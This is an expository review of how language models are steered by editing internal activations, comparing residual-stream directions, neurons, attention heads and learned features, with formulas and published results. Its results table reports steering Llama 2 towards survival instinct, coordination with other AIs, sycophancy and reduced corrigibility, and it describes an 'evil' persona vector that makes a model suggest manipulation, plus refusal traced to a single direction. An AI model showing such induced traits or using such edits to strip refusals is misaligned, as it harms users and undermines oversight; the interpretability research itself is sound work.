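# Choosing the right granularity for intervening on model internals

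## What can be edited inside a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and the last list determines how likely each possible next token is. Each list, computed at one place in the model for one token, is called an activation. Anyone who has the model's weights can pause the computation, change some of these numbers and let it continue. This is activation editing, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers call it steering when the aim is to make a behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering in French, more or less likely.

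Steering a language model requires choosing what to change inside it, from a single number to everything a layer computes. The unit of intervention is the part of the internal state that an edit changes as a whole. Granularity refers to both the size of that unit and the number of units, layers and tokens the edit affects.

### A layer adds to a running sum

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. What connects the layers is the residual stream, a running sum with one activation per token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

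$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. The sum starts from the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each block takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. Whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

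The attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of its attention heads. A head takes information from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The MLP handles each token separately. It maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number on its own, and maps the result back down to the width of the stream. The numbers after the nonlinearity are the MLP neurons, and a layer typically has about four times as many of them as the stream has coordinates. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, neuron $j$ has an activation $s_j$ and a fixed vector of output weights $v_j$, so the block's output is

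$$m = \sum_j s_j v_j .$$

Each edit to these units adds a vector to the residual stream at the point where it enters. Raising neuron $j$'s activation by $\delta$ adds $\delta v_j$, deleting a head subtracts that head's output, and steering adds the steering vector itself. The units differ in which vectors an edit can add. Later layers respond nonlinearly, so two edits of the same size can still lead to quite different text.

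### The basic edits

Most steering adds a vector $v$ to an activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A common choice of $v$ is the difference in means, which is the average activation on text that shows the behaviour minus the average on text that does not.

An edit can also set a value. It fixes coordinate $j$ at a constant, whatever the model had computed there:

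$$h'_j = c .$$

Adding a constant to the coordinate $h_j$ shifts it by the same amount on every input, whereas setting it to $c$ shifts it by $c - h_j$, which is large when $h_j$ is far from $c$ and zero when $h_j$ already equals $c$.

To remove a direction $d$ of length 1, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d .$$

If $d$ is one of the coordinate axes, this sets that coordinate to zero. Removing a whole head means overwriting its output, either with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) prefer the average in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, their survey of the units that interpretability researchers use. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and a neuron that normally has some other value may never output zero.

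Patching, finally, replaces the activation on an input $x$ with the value it takes on another input $x'$:

$$h'(x) = h(x') .$$

Mueller and colleagues give the example of the prompts "The key" and "The keys", measuring the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Patching between the two reveals only the units that respond to grammatical number. Overwriting a unit with a constant is less selective because it removes everything the unit carries. It might pick out a neuron that detects the word "dog", because the model needs that neuron to get the verb right after "dog", even though the neuron has nothing to do with agreement in general. Researchers use patching mostly for diagnosis and addition mostly for control, but the distinction between diagnosis and control is one of purpose. Zhang and colleagues point out that overwriting a head is the same operation whether the researcher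 wants to see what the head does or to stop a behaviour.

### Granularity is several choices at once

An edit can be small in one respect and large in another, so units cannot be ranked on a single scale of size from whole layers down to neurons.

One measure of an edit's size is its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can move the activation. Adding a steering vector or changing a single neuron has rank one, while replacing a head's output can move the stream along 64 or 128 directions. A steering vector is therefore much smaller than a head by rank, but it is large by number of coordinates, since a typical direction has a component in every coordinate of the stream. Which measure matters depends on the basis, the set of axes used to decompose the activation. Mueller and colleagues call a unit basis-aligned if it is one of the model's own coordinates or a set of them.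 A direction that mixes coordinates is not basis-aligned, and finding it requires mixing weights that are not part of the model.

The number of edits also depends on which layers and token positions are chosen. The same vector can be added once, at a middle layer and the last token of the prompt, or at every layer and every token of the reply. For a 32-layer model and a 200-token reply, the second option makes 6,400 additions. Two studies that both steer "with one direction" may therefore differ greatly in how much they edit. Neuron counts can also depend on token positions. Arora and colleagues, for example, count one neuron at two token positions as two units.

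An edit can be so coarse that we learn nothing from it. All the information in a model passes through each layer's output, so patching that output at every token position with its value on another input makes the model behave exactly as though it had received the other input. The patch becomes informative when it is narrowed to some positions or to part of the activation.

| Unit | What an edit can move | Number of candidates | How one finds it |
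|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at a layer | Every coordinate of the stream | One per layer | Try each |
| Attention head | One head's output, often 64 or 128 dimensions | Many per layer, far fewer than neurons | Try each |
| MLP neuron | One number, hence one fixed direction of the stream | About four times the stream's width per layer | Try each, or rank by gradients |
| Steering vector | One direction, usually across all coordinates | Infinitely many | Contrasting or labelled examples |
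| SAE feature | One direction from a learned dictionary | The size of the dictionary | Train a sparse autoencoder, then select |
| Low-rank subspace | A few directions together | Infinitely many | Optimise on paired examples |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the table is a separate network that learns to express activations as sums of a few dictionary directions. The table omits sets of neurons because $n$ neurons form $2^n - 1$ possible sets, which is too many to search exhaustively.

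### Where a single coordinate means something

Whether it makes sense to edit a single coordinate depends on where in the model it sits. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a test in which an activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that come next are multiplied by its inverse. If this leaves the model unchanged, the activation has no privileged basis, meaning its original coordinates were arbitrary and the new ones are just as good.

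A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately can give a different result if the vector is rotated first and rotated back afterward. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But rotating $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. The architecture therefore gives the axes of MLP neurons a special role. The residual stream has no such axes, because every block reads from it and writes to it through linear maps that could absorb a rotation.

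Arora and colleagues found that this distinction matters in practice. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the smallest set of units that suffices for subject–verb agreement, using either MLP neurons or coordinates of the MLP's output, which holds the same information after the final linear map. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. The term "neuron" can therefore be misleading, because much of the literature, including the survey by Mueller and colleagues, uses it for any coordinate of any activation.

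Some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than the rest, although in theory none should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model of 200 million parameters in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers out of 1,280 coordinates. They rotated the trained model's stream at random and its performance barely changed, so the model did not need those axes. They then trained models with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned equally well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream. They also ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes, which left the training algorithm as the main suspect. Adam, the usual optimizer, scales the update of each coordinate separately and so favours the axes in which the weights happen to be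 stored.

Later work supports the view that the Adam optimizer causes these outliers in the residual stream. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced them in a 12-million-parameter model and found no privileged basis after training with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that keeps its statistics in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminates the outliers. A coordinate with an unusually large value may therefore be a by-product of training rather than evidence of a concept. Setting it to an ordinary value is still a big edit because the original value was so large.

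### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (1, 2)$, and the later layers produce some behaviour in proportion to $h \cdot d$, where $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the concept's direction. Initially, $h \cdot d = 2.2$.

Adding $2d$ gives $(2.2, 3.6)$ and raises $h \cdot d$ to 4.2. Raising only the second coordinate of the original $h$ by 2.5 gives $(1, 4.5)$ and also raises $h \cdot d$ to 4.2, so the two edits are indistinguishable on the target behaviour.

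The two edits have different side effects. The original activation has a component of 0.4 along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the direction perpendicular to $d$. The first edit preserves this component, while the second increases it by 1.5 to 1.9. However, the first edit shifts the first coordinate by 1.2, which the second leaves unchanged.

Suppose the model stores something that should be preserved, such as the language of the reply, along the perpendicular direction. The edit along $d$ then leaves it unchanged, while the single-coordinate edit alters it. If the language is stored in the first coordinate instead, the reverse is true. The edit along $d$ is the shortest that achieves the target effect, with length 2 against 2.5 for the single-coordinate edit, but it can still alter something that should be preserved. Which edit is more precise depends on where the model stores what should be preserved,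 and this can't be determined from the target effect alone.

### More concepts than coordinates

Two coordinates are enough to change one behaviour while preserving another, provided that both directions are known and not parallel. With more behaviours to preserve, their directions may span the whole space, and then every edit affects at least one of those behaviours.

Many researchers believe that language models store more concepts than they have coordinates, so the concepts' directions must overlap. This is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but it stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when each was rarely active. Overlap is workable in the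 second case because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of noise.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write out the interference. Let the activation be a sum of concept directions $w_j$, each multiplied by the strength $f_j$ of its concept, and let a later layer read concept $i$ along a direction $v_i$. Leaving out noise, the reading is

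$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i) f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j) f_j .$$

The sum on the right is cross-talk. Adding $\alpha w_k$ changes the reading of every other concept $i$ by $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot w_k)$, so the overlap between directions determines the direct side effects of steering.

In one example, three concepts have directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so every pair has an overlap of $-0.5$. If only the second concept is active, with strength 1, adding twice the first concept's direction raises the first concept's reading from $-0.5$ to 1.5, as intended. But the edit also erases the second concept, whose reading falls from 1 to 0.

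Real models have far more dimensions than a plane. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and ten times as many concepts, each overlap is only about 0.015 if the overlaps are spread as evenly as possible, so steering one concept moves any other by 1.5 percent as much. But there are about 40,000 other concepts, and the squares of these small shifts add up to nine times the square of the intended one. Whether this does harm depends on how well the later nonlinearities filter out many small disturbances, which can't be determined from the geometry alone.

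The even spread is an idealisation. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that related concepts overlap because they are related, and finds support for this in a fairly small set of concepts for which human ratings exist. Steering along one concept's direction would then shift related concepts by much more than 1.5 percent. It is also uncertain how far the theory applies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

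The usual evidence for superposition is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can also happen without superposition. Shi and colleagues show this with two concepts on perpendicular axes. When the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions remain perpendicular and the concepts don't interfere with each other. If the axes are only rotated, editing along the right direction avoids the side effects of editing neurons. Under superposition, a better direction can reduce the side effects, but there may be no direction that avoids them all.

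### Criteria for comparing units

Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for judging a unit, whatever the purpose. Sparsity is how little of the model the unit includes, and generality is the range of inputs on which it works. Selectivity is whether it bears on the phenomenon of interest and on as little else as possible. Faithfulness is whether it matches what the original model computes. Neurons and heads are faithful by construction, but a direction found by optimisation may not be, since it can reflect things the model never used.

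They then weight these criteria by goal. Explaining a behaviour also requires units that people can understand. When testing a hypothesis about a mechanism, understanding the unit matters less than whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. For steering and editing, they set understandability aside and put task performance first, using sparsity and generality to choose between units that perform about equally well. Faithfulness hardly matters here, because any edit that changes the behaviour trivially satisfies it.

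In steering, performance on the task is called the target effect, and the unintended changes that poor selectivity causes in other behaviours, fluency or general ability are called collateral damage. Mueller and colleagues expect finer units to do better on sparsity and selectivity, and coarser ones to do better on generality and ease of search. This is only a rule of thumb, since in the two-coordinate example the sparser edit was more selective in one case and less selective in the other. Studies seldom measure selectivity directly, because researchers tend to assume that a faithful, sparse unit will also be selective. The survey lists this assumption as still unverified.

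## The case for one direction in the residual stream

The simplest way to steer a model is to compute a difference in means at one layer and add it to the residual stream. Since all later layers read the stream, a vector added at layer 13 reaches every head and MLP after that layer. The vector can also point in any direction, unlike an edit to a single head or neuron, so researchers don't first have to find which component produces the behaviour.

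The method also takes little compute, because it needs no gradients. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports computing a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs. The time saved at this scale is modest, but skipping the backward pass also reduces memory use.

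Finally, the recipe carries over to almost any transformer, since they all have a residual stream. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used it on Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo models, with only one model-specific adjustment, a correction for how Mistral splits digits into tokens. The recipe remains a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews several recipes and adopts the difference in means because it is simpler and well supported.

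### How to compute and apply the vector

Panickssery and colleagues named their version contrastive activation addition. It has four steps.

1. Collect questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. A question about short-sightedness might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each question $x_i$ gives two prompts, which are identical except that one ends with the letter of the short-sighted answer, $y_i^+$, and the other with the letter of the patient one, $y_i^-$.
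2. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at layer $\ell$, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the two activations and average over all $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i, y_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

4. While the model writes its reply to a new prompt, add $\alpha v$ to the stream at layer $\ell$.

Subtraction cancels what the two prompts have in common, such as the topic of the question. The answer letter differs, but its contribution averages out if the short-sighted answer is A as often as B. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit shifts the average activation of the negative examples onto the average of the positive ones.

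The number of examples this takes depends on the behaviour, but it is roughly one or two hundred. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors from 5 to 30 random examples vary widely, while those from 200 to 500 are almost identical. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same model, compared vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, exceeded 0.95 for most behaviours.

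The usual way to choose the layer is to try them all. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 of 32 worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The activations for the two kinds of answer begin to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly, so there is little to extract from earlier layers. But a vector extracted at layer 13 also works when added at other layers, and works even better at some earlier ones. Its effect drops steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model has used the information by then.

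Steering involves two choices of token position, where to extract the vector and where to add it, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives them separate notation. Panickssery and colleagues extract at the answer letter but add at every token after the prompt. A direction found at an answer letter may not have the same meaning in the middle of a sentence. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors from the last token of the prompt did not steer reliably, while vectors fitted to the average over the whole prompt did. To check that the direction matters and not just the vector's length, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also tests random vectors of the same length.

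The last choice is the strength. Larger multipliers change the behaviour more but degrade the text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range after looking at the output. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this trade-off to choose the layer. It applies a strength of 2 at each candidate layer, has another model score the replies from 0 to 100, and picks the layer that produces the most of the trait while keeping coherence at 50 or above. The stream's activations grow rapidly with depth, so the same vector is smaller relative to them at later layers, and a sweep with one fixed multiplier may favour the wrong layer.

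### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

An earlier version of this method, activation addition, used a single pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, for instance one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues objected that this did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and tested the result on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat.

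The table gives results for six of these behaviours in the 13B model, with the vector added at layer 13. Each number is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. Corrigibility here means accepting changes to one's goals, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
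|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of the effects were large, though adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy. The vectors also carried over from multiple choice to free text. In the 7B model, GPT-4's rating of short-sightedness in written replies rose from 1.65 to 4.38 out of 10.

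Steering also strengthened the effect of a system prompt. A prompt asking for corrigibility raised the corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Adding steering to fine-tuning gave less consistent results, with only three of the seven behaviours moving further in both directions. Scores on a test of general knowledge changed little.

Vectors from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, which suggests that chat training does not create these directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) later extracted vectors for four traits from checkpoints saved during pretraining.

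### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues automated the collection of examples in 2025. Their method for extracting persona vectors starts with a trait's name and a one-sentence description, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the method averages its activations over all tokens of each response. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two kinds of prompt. Extraction and steering both use the tokens of a reply, which avoids the mismatch between an answer letter and ordinary text.

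Raising the steering strength then tends to strengthen the trait. Lambert describes a model steered towards "evil" that gives slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5 and writes extreme content at 2.5. *PERSONA* (2026) tests ten personality poles, such as extraversion and introversion, at strengths from −1 to 2. Three judge models from different organisations all scored the traits as rising steadily with strength. The trend may reverse beyond this range, as Lambert cites research in which the effect eventually declines.

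Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and found that steering does little to increase many of them. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and at strengths up to 2.5. A trait counts as steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, and as natural if it starts at 70 or more and gains at most 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one resisted steering. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five resisted. For the remaining trait, the method failed at the first step because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples.

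The natural traits are weaker evidence against steering than these counts suggest. They included all nine traits of a capable agent, such as resourcefulness, and steering can't raise a trait much if it already scores near the top. Zeng and colleagues used only positive strengths, so they did not test whether subtracting the vector would suppress such a trait. The compute they report is more of a problem for the case. A full search over layers and strengths takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait with no limit on reply length, while computing a vector takes only a few minutes.

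Steering along one direction can also lose its effect in a new context. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steering shifted a model's choice between extraverted and introverted statements, but not once a system prompt described a character. By contrast, in the earlier result on Llama 2, steering added to the effect of a prompt. Directions also don't always work independently when combined. *VIAS* (2026), which presents a method for steering towards several values at once, notes that different values can have nearly parallel vectors, which no reweighting can separate. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B by adding both vectors at once. Some pairs of steerable traits suppressed each other, but pairs that included a natural trait never did.

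Lambert reports that fine-tuning outperforms steering for giving a model a lasting character. The case for using one direction is stronger in experiments and temporary changes, where ease of use matters more.

### Evidence from production models

These studies used open-weight models of at most 20 billion parameters. The evidence for production models comes from Anthropic, whose interpretability researchers have edited at least two kinds of unit. Billa cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who represented 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as directions and found that these directions affect the model's behaviour. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues amplified a single SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to produce "Golden Gate Claude". One direction can thus influence a much larger model, but these results do not show which unit works best in a safety audit, which aims to uncover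 behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

The best-known example in open-weight models is refusal, which researchers have traced to a single direction in many chat models. We shouldn't expect every behaviour to work this way.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Tan and colleagues had shown in 2024 that contrastive activation addition works on some datasets and fails on others, and Braun set out to explain why. The study uses Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and 36 datasets of two-answer questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs and tested it at strength 1 on 500 other questions. The outcome is the difference between the logits of the two answers, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

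$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-).$$

A question counts as anti-steerable if steering lowers $m$, so that the edit makes the intended answer less likely relative to the other.

The vectors worked on average, but they moved about a third of all test questions in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3 percent in some datasets to 50 percent in others. At 50 percent, steering an individual question is no better than chance, which is easy to miss if you look only at the average effect.

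Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict how well a vector works. One is whether the examples agree on a direction. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the two activations for question $i$, so that the steering vector $v$ is the average of all $\Delta_i$. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel and $v$ comes out short. When all differences have the same length $L$, the average cosine is exactly

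$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(\Delta_i, v) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L}.$$

The lengths vary little within each dataset, so this is a fair approximation. In the most steerable datasets, the typical difference is about twice as long as $v$, so the average cosine is about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. In the least steerable ones, it is more than four times as long, so the cosine is below 0.25. Even where steering works well, the vector only roughly summarizes what changes from one example to the next.

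The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes. Braun projected all activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

the distance between the two averages in units of the typical spread. Suppose both classes follow a normal distribution with equal spread. With $d' = 4$, only about 2 percent of the negative examples lie on the positive side of the midpoint, while with $d' = 1$ it is 31 percent. In the second case, an activation's position on the line says little about which answer it belongs to, and moving it along the line is less likely to change the answer. Both agreement and separation had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the effect and with the share of anti-steerable questions.

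Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven formats, which combined answer letters, explicit instructions and five worked examples in different ways. The resulting vectors sometimes differed greatly, with cosines ranging from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. Yet no format was clearly best, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard in all of them. Braun concludes that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour, and that a constant shift may be too simple to capture this representation.

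However, adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more closely without making steering more reliable. Agreement can therefore help rank behaviours without causing steering to work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all tests used the plain format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it. All the results also come from multiple-choice questions in one 7-billion-parameter model, so the thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

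### Predicting the layer and the concept

Braun's measures help to decide whether a behaviour is worth steering, but not which layer to steer. Billa's study addresses both questions with a measure that requires no training. It applies the model's final readout to the residual stream at each layer, a technique called the logit lens. The measure, $A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$, is the share of prompts on which the highest-scoring token at layer $\ell$ is the correct answer. Billa then computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with a target answer and other prompts, added it to the activations on the other prompts, and recorded the change in the target's probability.

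Billa compared layers on five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and continuing a sequence. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the readout's accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across layers. Depth explains part of this correlation, since both quantities increase towards the end of the model, but a pooled correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for depth. Choosing the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ gave nearly the best possible result for four of the five tasks. It failed on geography because accuracy peaked at the last layer, where steering did almost nothing. Excluding the last layer fixed this.

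In a demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. When steered at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

The success of middle layers in Llama 2 does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured different things. Billa measured the probability of one particular next token. Near the end of the model, the steering vector passes almost directly into the readout, so an edit works if the readout turns the vector into a higher score for that token. A disposition such as corrigibility affects many words of a reply rather than a single token, so the edit may need to come early enough for later layers to act on it. The case for late layers is therefore strong for short factual answers but untested for most behaviours that people want to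 steer.

To compare concepts, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and got usable results from up to 24. Across five models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points, while steering on concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than one point. As a rule of thumb, Billa expects steering to fail when the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ is below 0.05 and to be viable when it is above 0.1.

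These correlations partly reflect concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among families with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama. Each of these figures is based on 9 to 14 families. When Billa compared tasks that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not significant.

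Billa also tested whether a concept that the readout misses is absent or stored in another form. A small neural network trained to correct the stream before the readout recovered every geography answer in Gemma-2-2B at its best layer, where the plain readout reached 28 percent. An ordinary linear classifier was a poor guide to where steering would work, because its accuracy was over 93 percent at every layer, including those where steering did nothing. In thousands of dimensions, some direction separates almost any two small groups of examples. The same caution applies to Braun's finding that trained classifiers separated the two classes even in datasets that were hard to steer.

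Billa infers that difference-in-means steering fails when a concept is present but not aligned with the readout. Billa suggests that SAE features might work in those cases, but did not test them.

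## The case for attention heads

Only attention heads move information between tokens, so an instruction at the start of a prompt can affect the hundredth word of the reply only through them. For this reason, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched only the heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, make a similar argument about behaviours such as writing in verse, which can't be recognised from any single token of a reply.

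The argument does not rule out steering the residual stream, because later heads also pick up whatever a steering vector adds there. The stronger reasons for intervening on heads are practical. There are few enough heads, 448 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, to test each one and rank them by their effect. If only a few matter for a behaviour, an edit can leave the others alone.

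### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) began this line of work in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where they tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They gave the model each question with an answer and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from this output whether the answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy. A single probe on the outputs of all heads reached only 84.4 percent, so the best head's output contained nearly all the information about truth that a linear classifier could find.

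The method then edits the heads with the most accurate probes. To the output $z_h$ of each selected head it adds a multiple of a direction $\theta_h$:

$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h .$$

The direction that worked best was the difference between the head's mean outputs on true and false answers. $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, so the strength $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on 48 of the model's 1,024 heads and a strength of 15, which pushes those heads' outputs far outside their usual range.

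The score combined truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid all falsehoods by declining to comment. With 5 percent of the questions as training data, the edit raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. Putting worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5 percent, and using both raised it to 51.4 percent. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the edit doubled the score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

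The evidence for selecting heads comes from a comparison in LLaMA-7B, with the strength of the edit tuned separately for each variant. Editing the selected heads scored 42.3 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for editing all heads. Editing an equal number of single coordinates scored 39.2 percent and disrupted ordinary text much more. The best strength was 20 for the selected heads and 5 for all heads. Selection seems to help because it allows stronger edits before the answers become uninformative.

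The contrast with residual-stream steering is smaller than it looks. A fixed matrix $Q_h$ maps each head's output into the stream, so at every layer the edit adds one constant vector,

$$v = \alpha \sum_h \sigma_h\, Q_h \theta_h ,$$

which Li and colleagues can even store permanently in the model's bias terms. Inference-Time Intervention is thus a form of steering with vectors at several layers. Ranking the heads determines which layers to steer, and restricts each vector to directions that the selected heads can write.

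### Function vectors

Probes find heads that carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Todd and colleagues instead ranked heads by causal effect. Their prompts give examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, and end with a new word. The researchers build a function vector for a task $t$ in five steps.

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the task. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$.
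2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace one head's output with its average, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$\text{CIE}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}).$$

4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects.
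5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t} .$$

Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B, about 2 percent of the total in both. They then added $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts without examples. Over six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions the model gets right when it sees ten examples. Later work has repeated the procedure on 36 models.

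Adding the average activation of a whole layer gave only 9.5 percent in GPT-J. This favours heads, but the baseline is a plain average rather than a difference in means, so the result does not show whether function vectors beat an ordinary steering vector. The edit also adds a single direction to the residual stream, and the heads are used only to find that direction.

### Generative Causal Mediation

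Todd and colleagues could measure success by the probability of one correct answer, but refusing a request and writing verse have no single correct answer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), therefore scores each head by its effect on the probability of a whole response.

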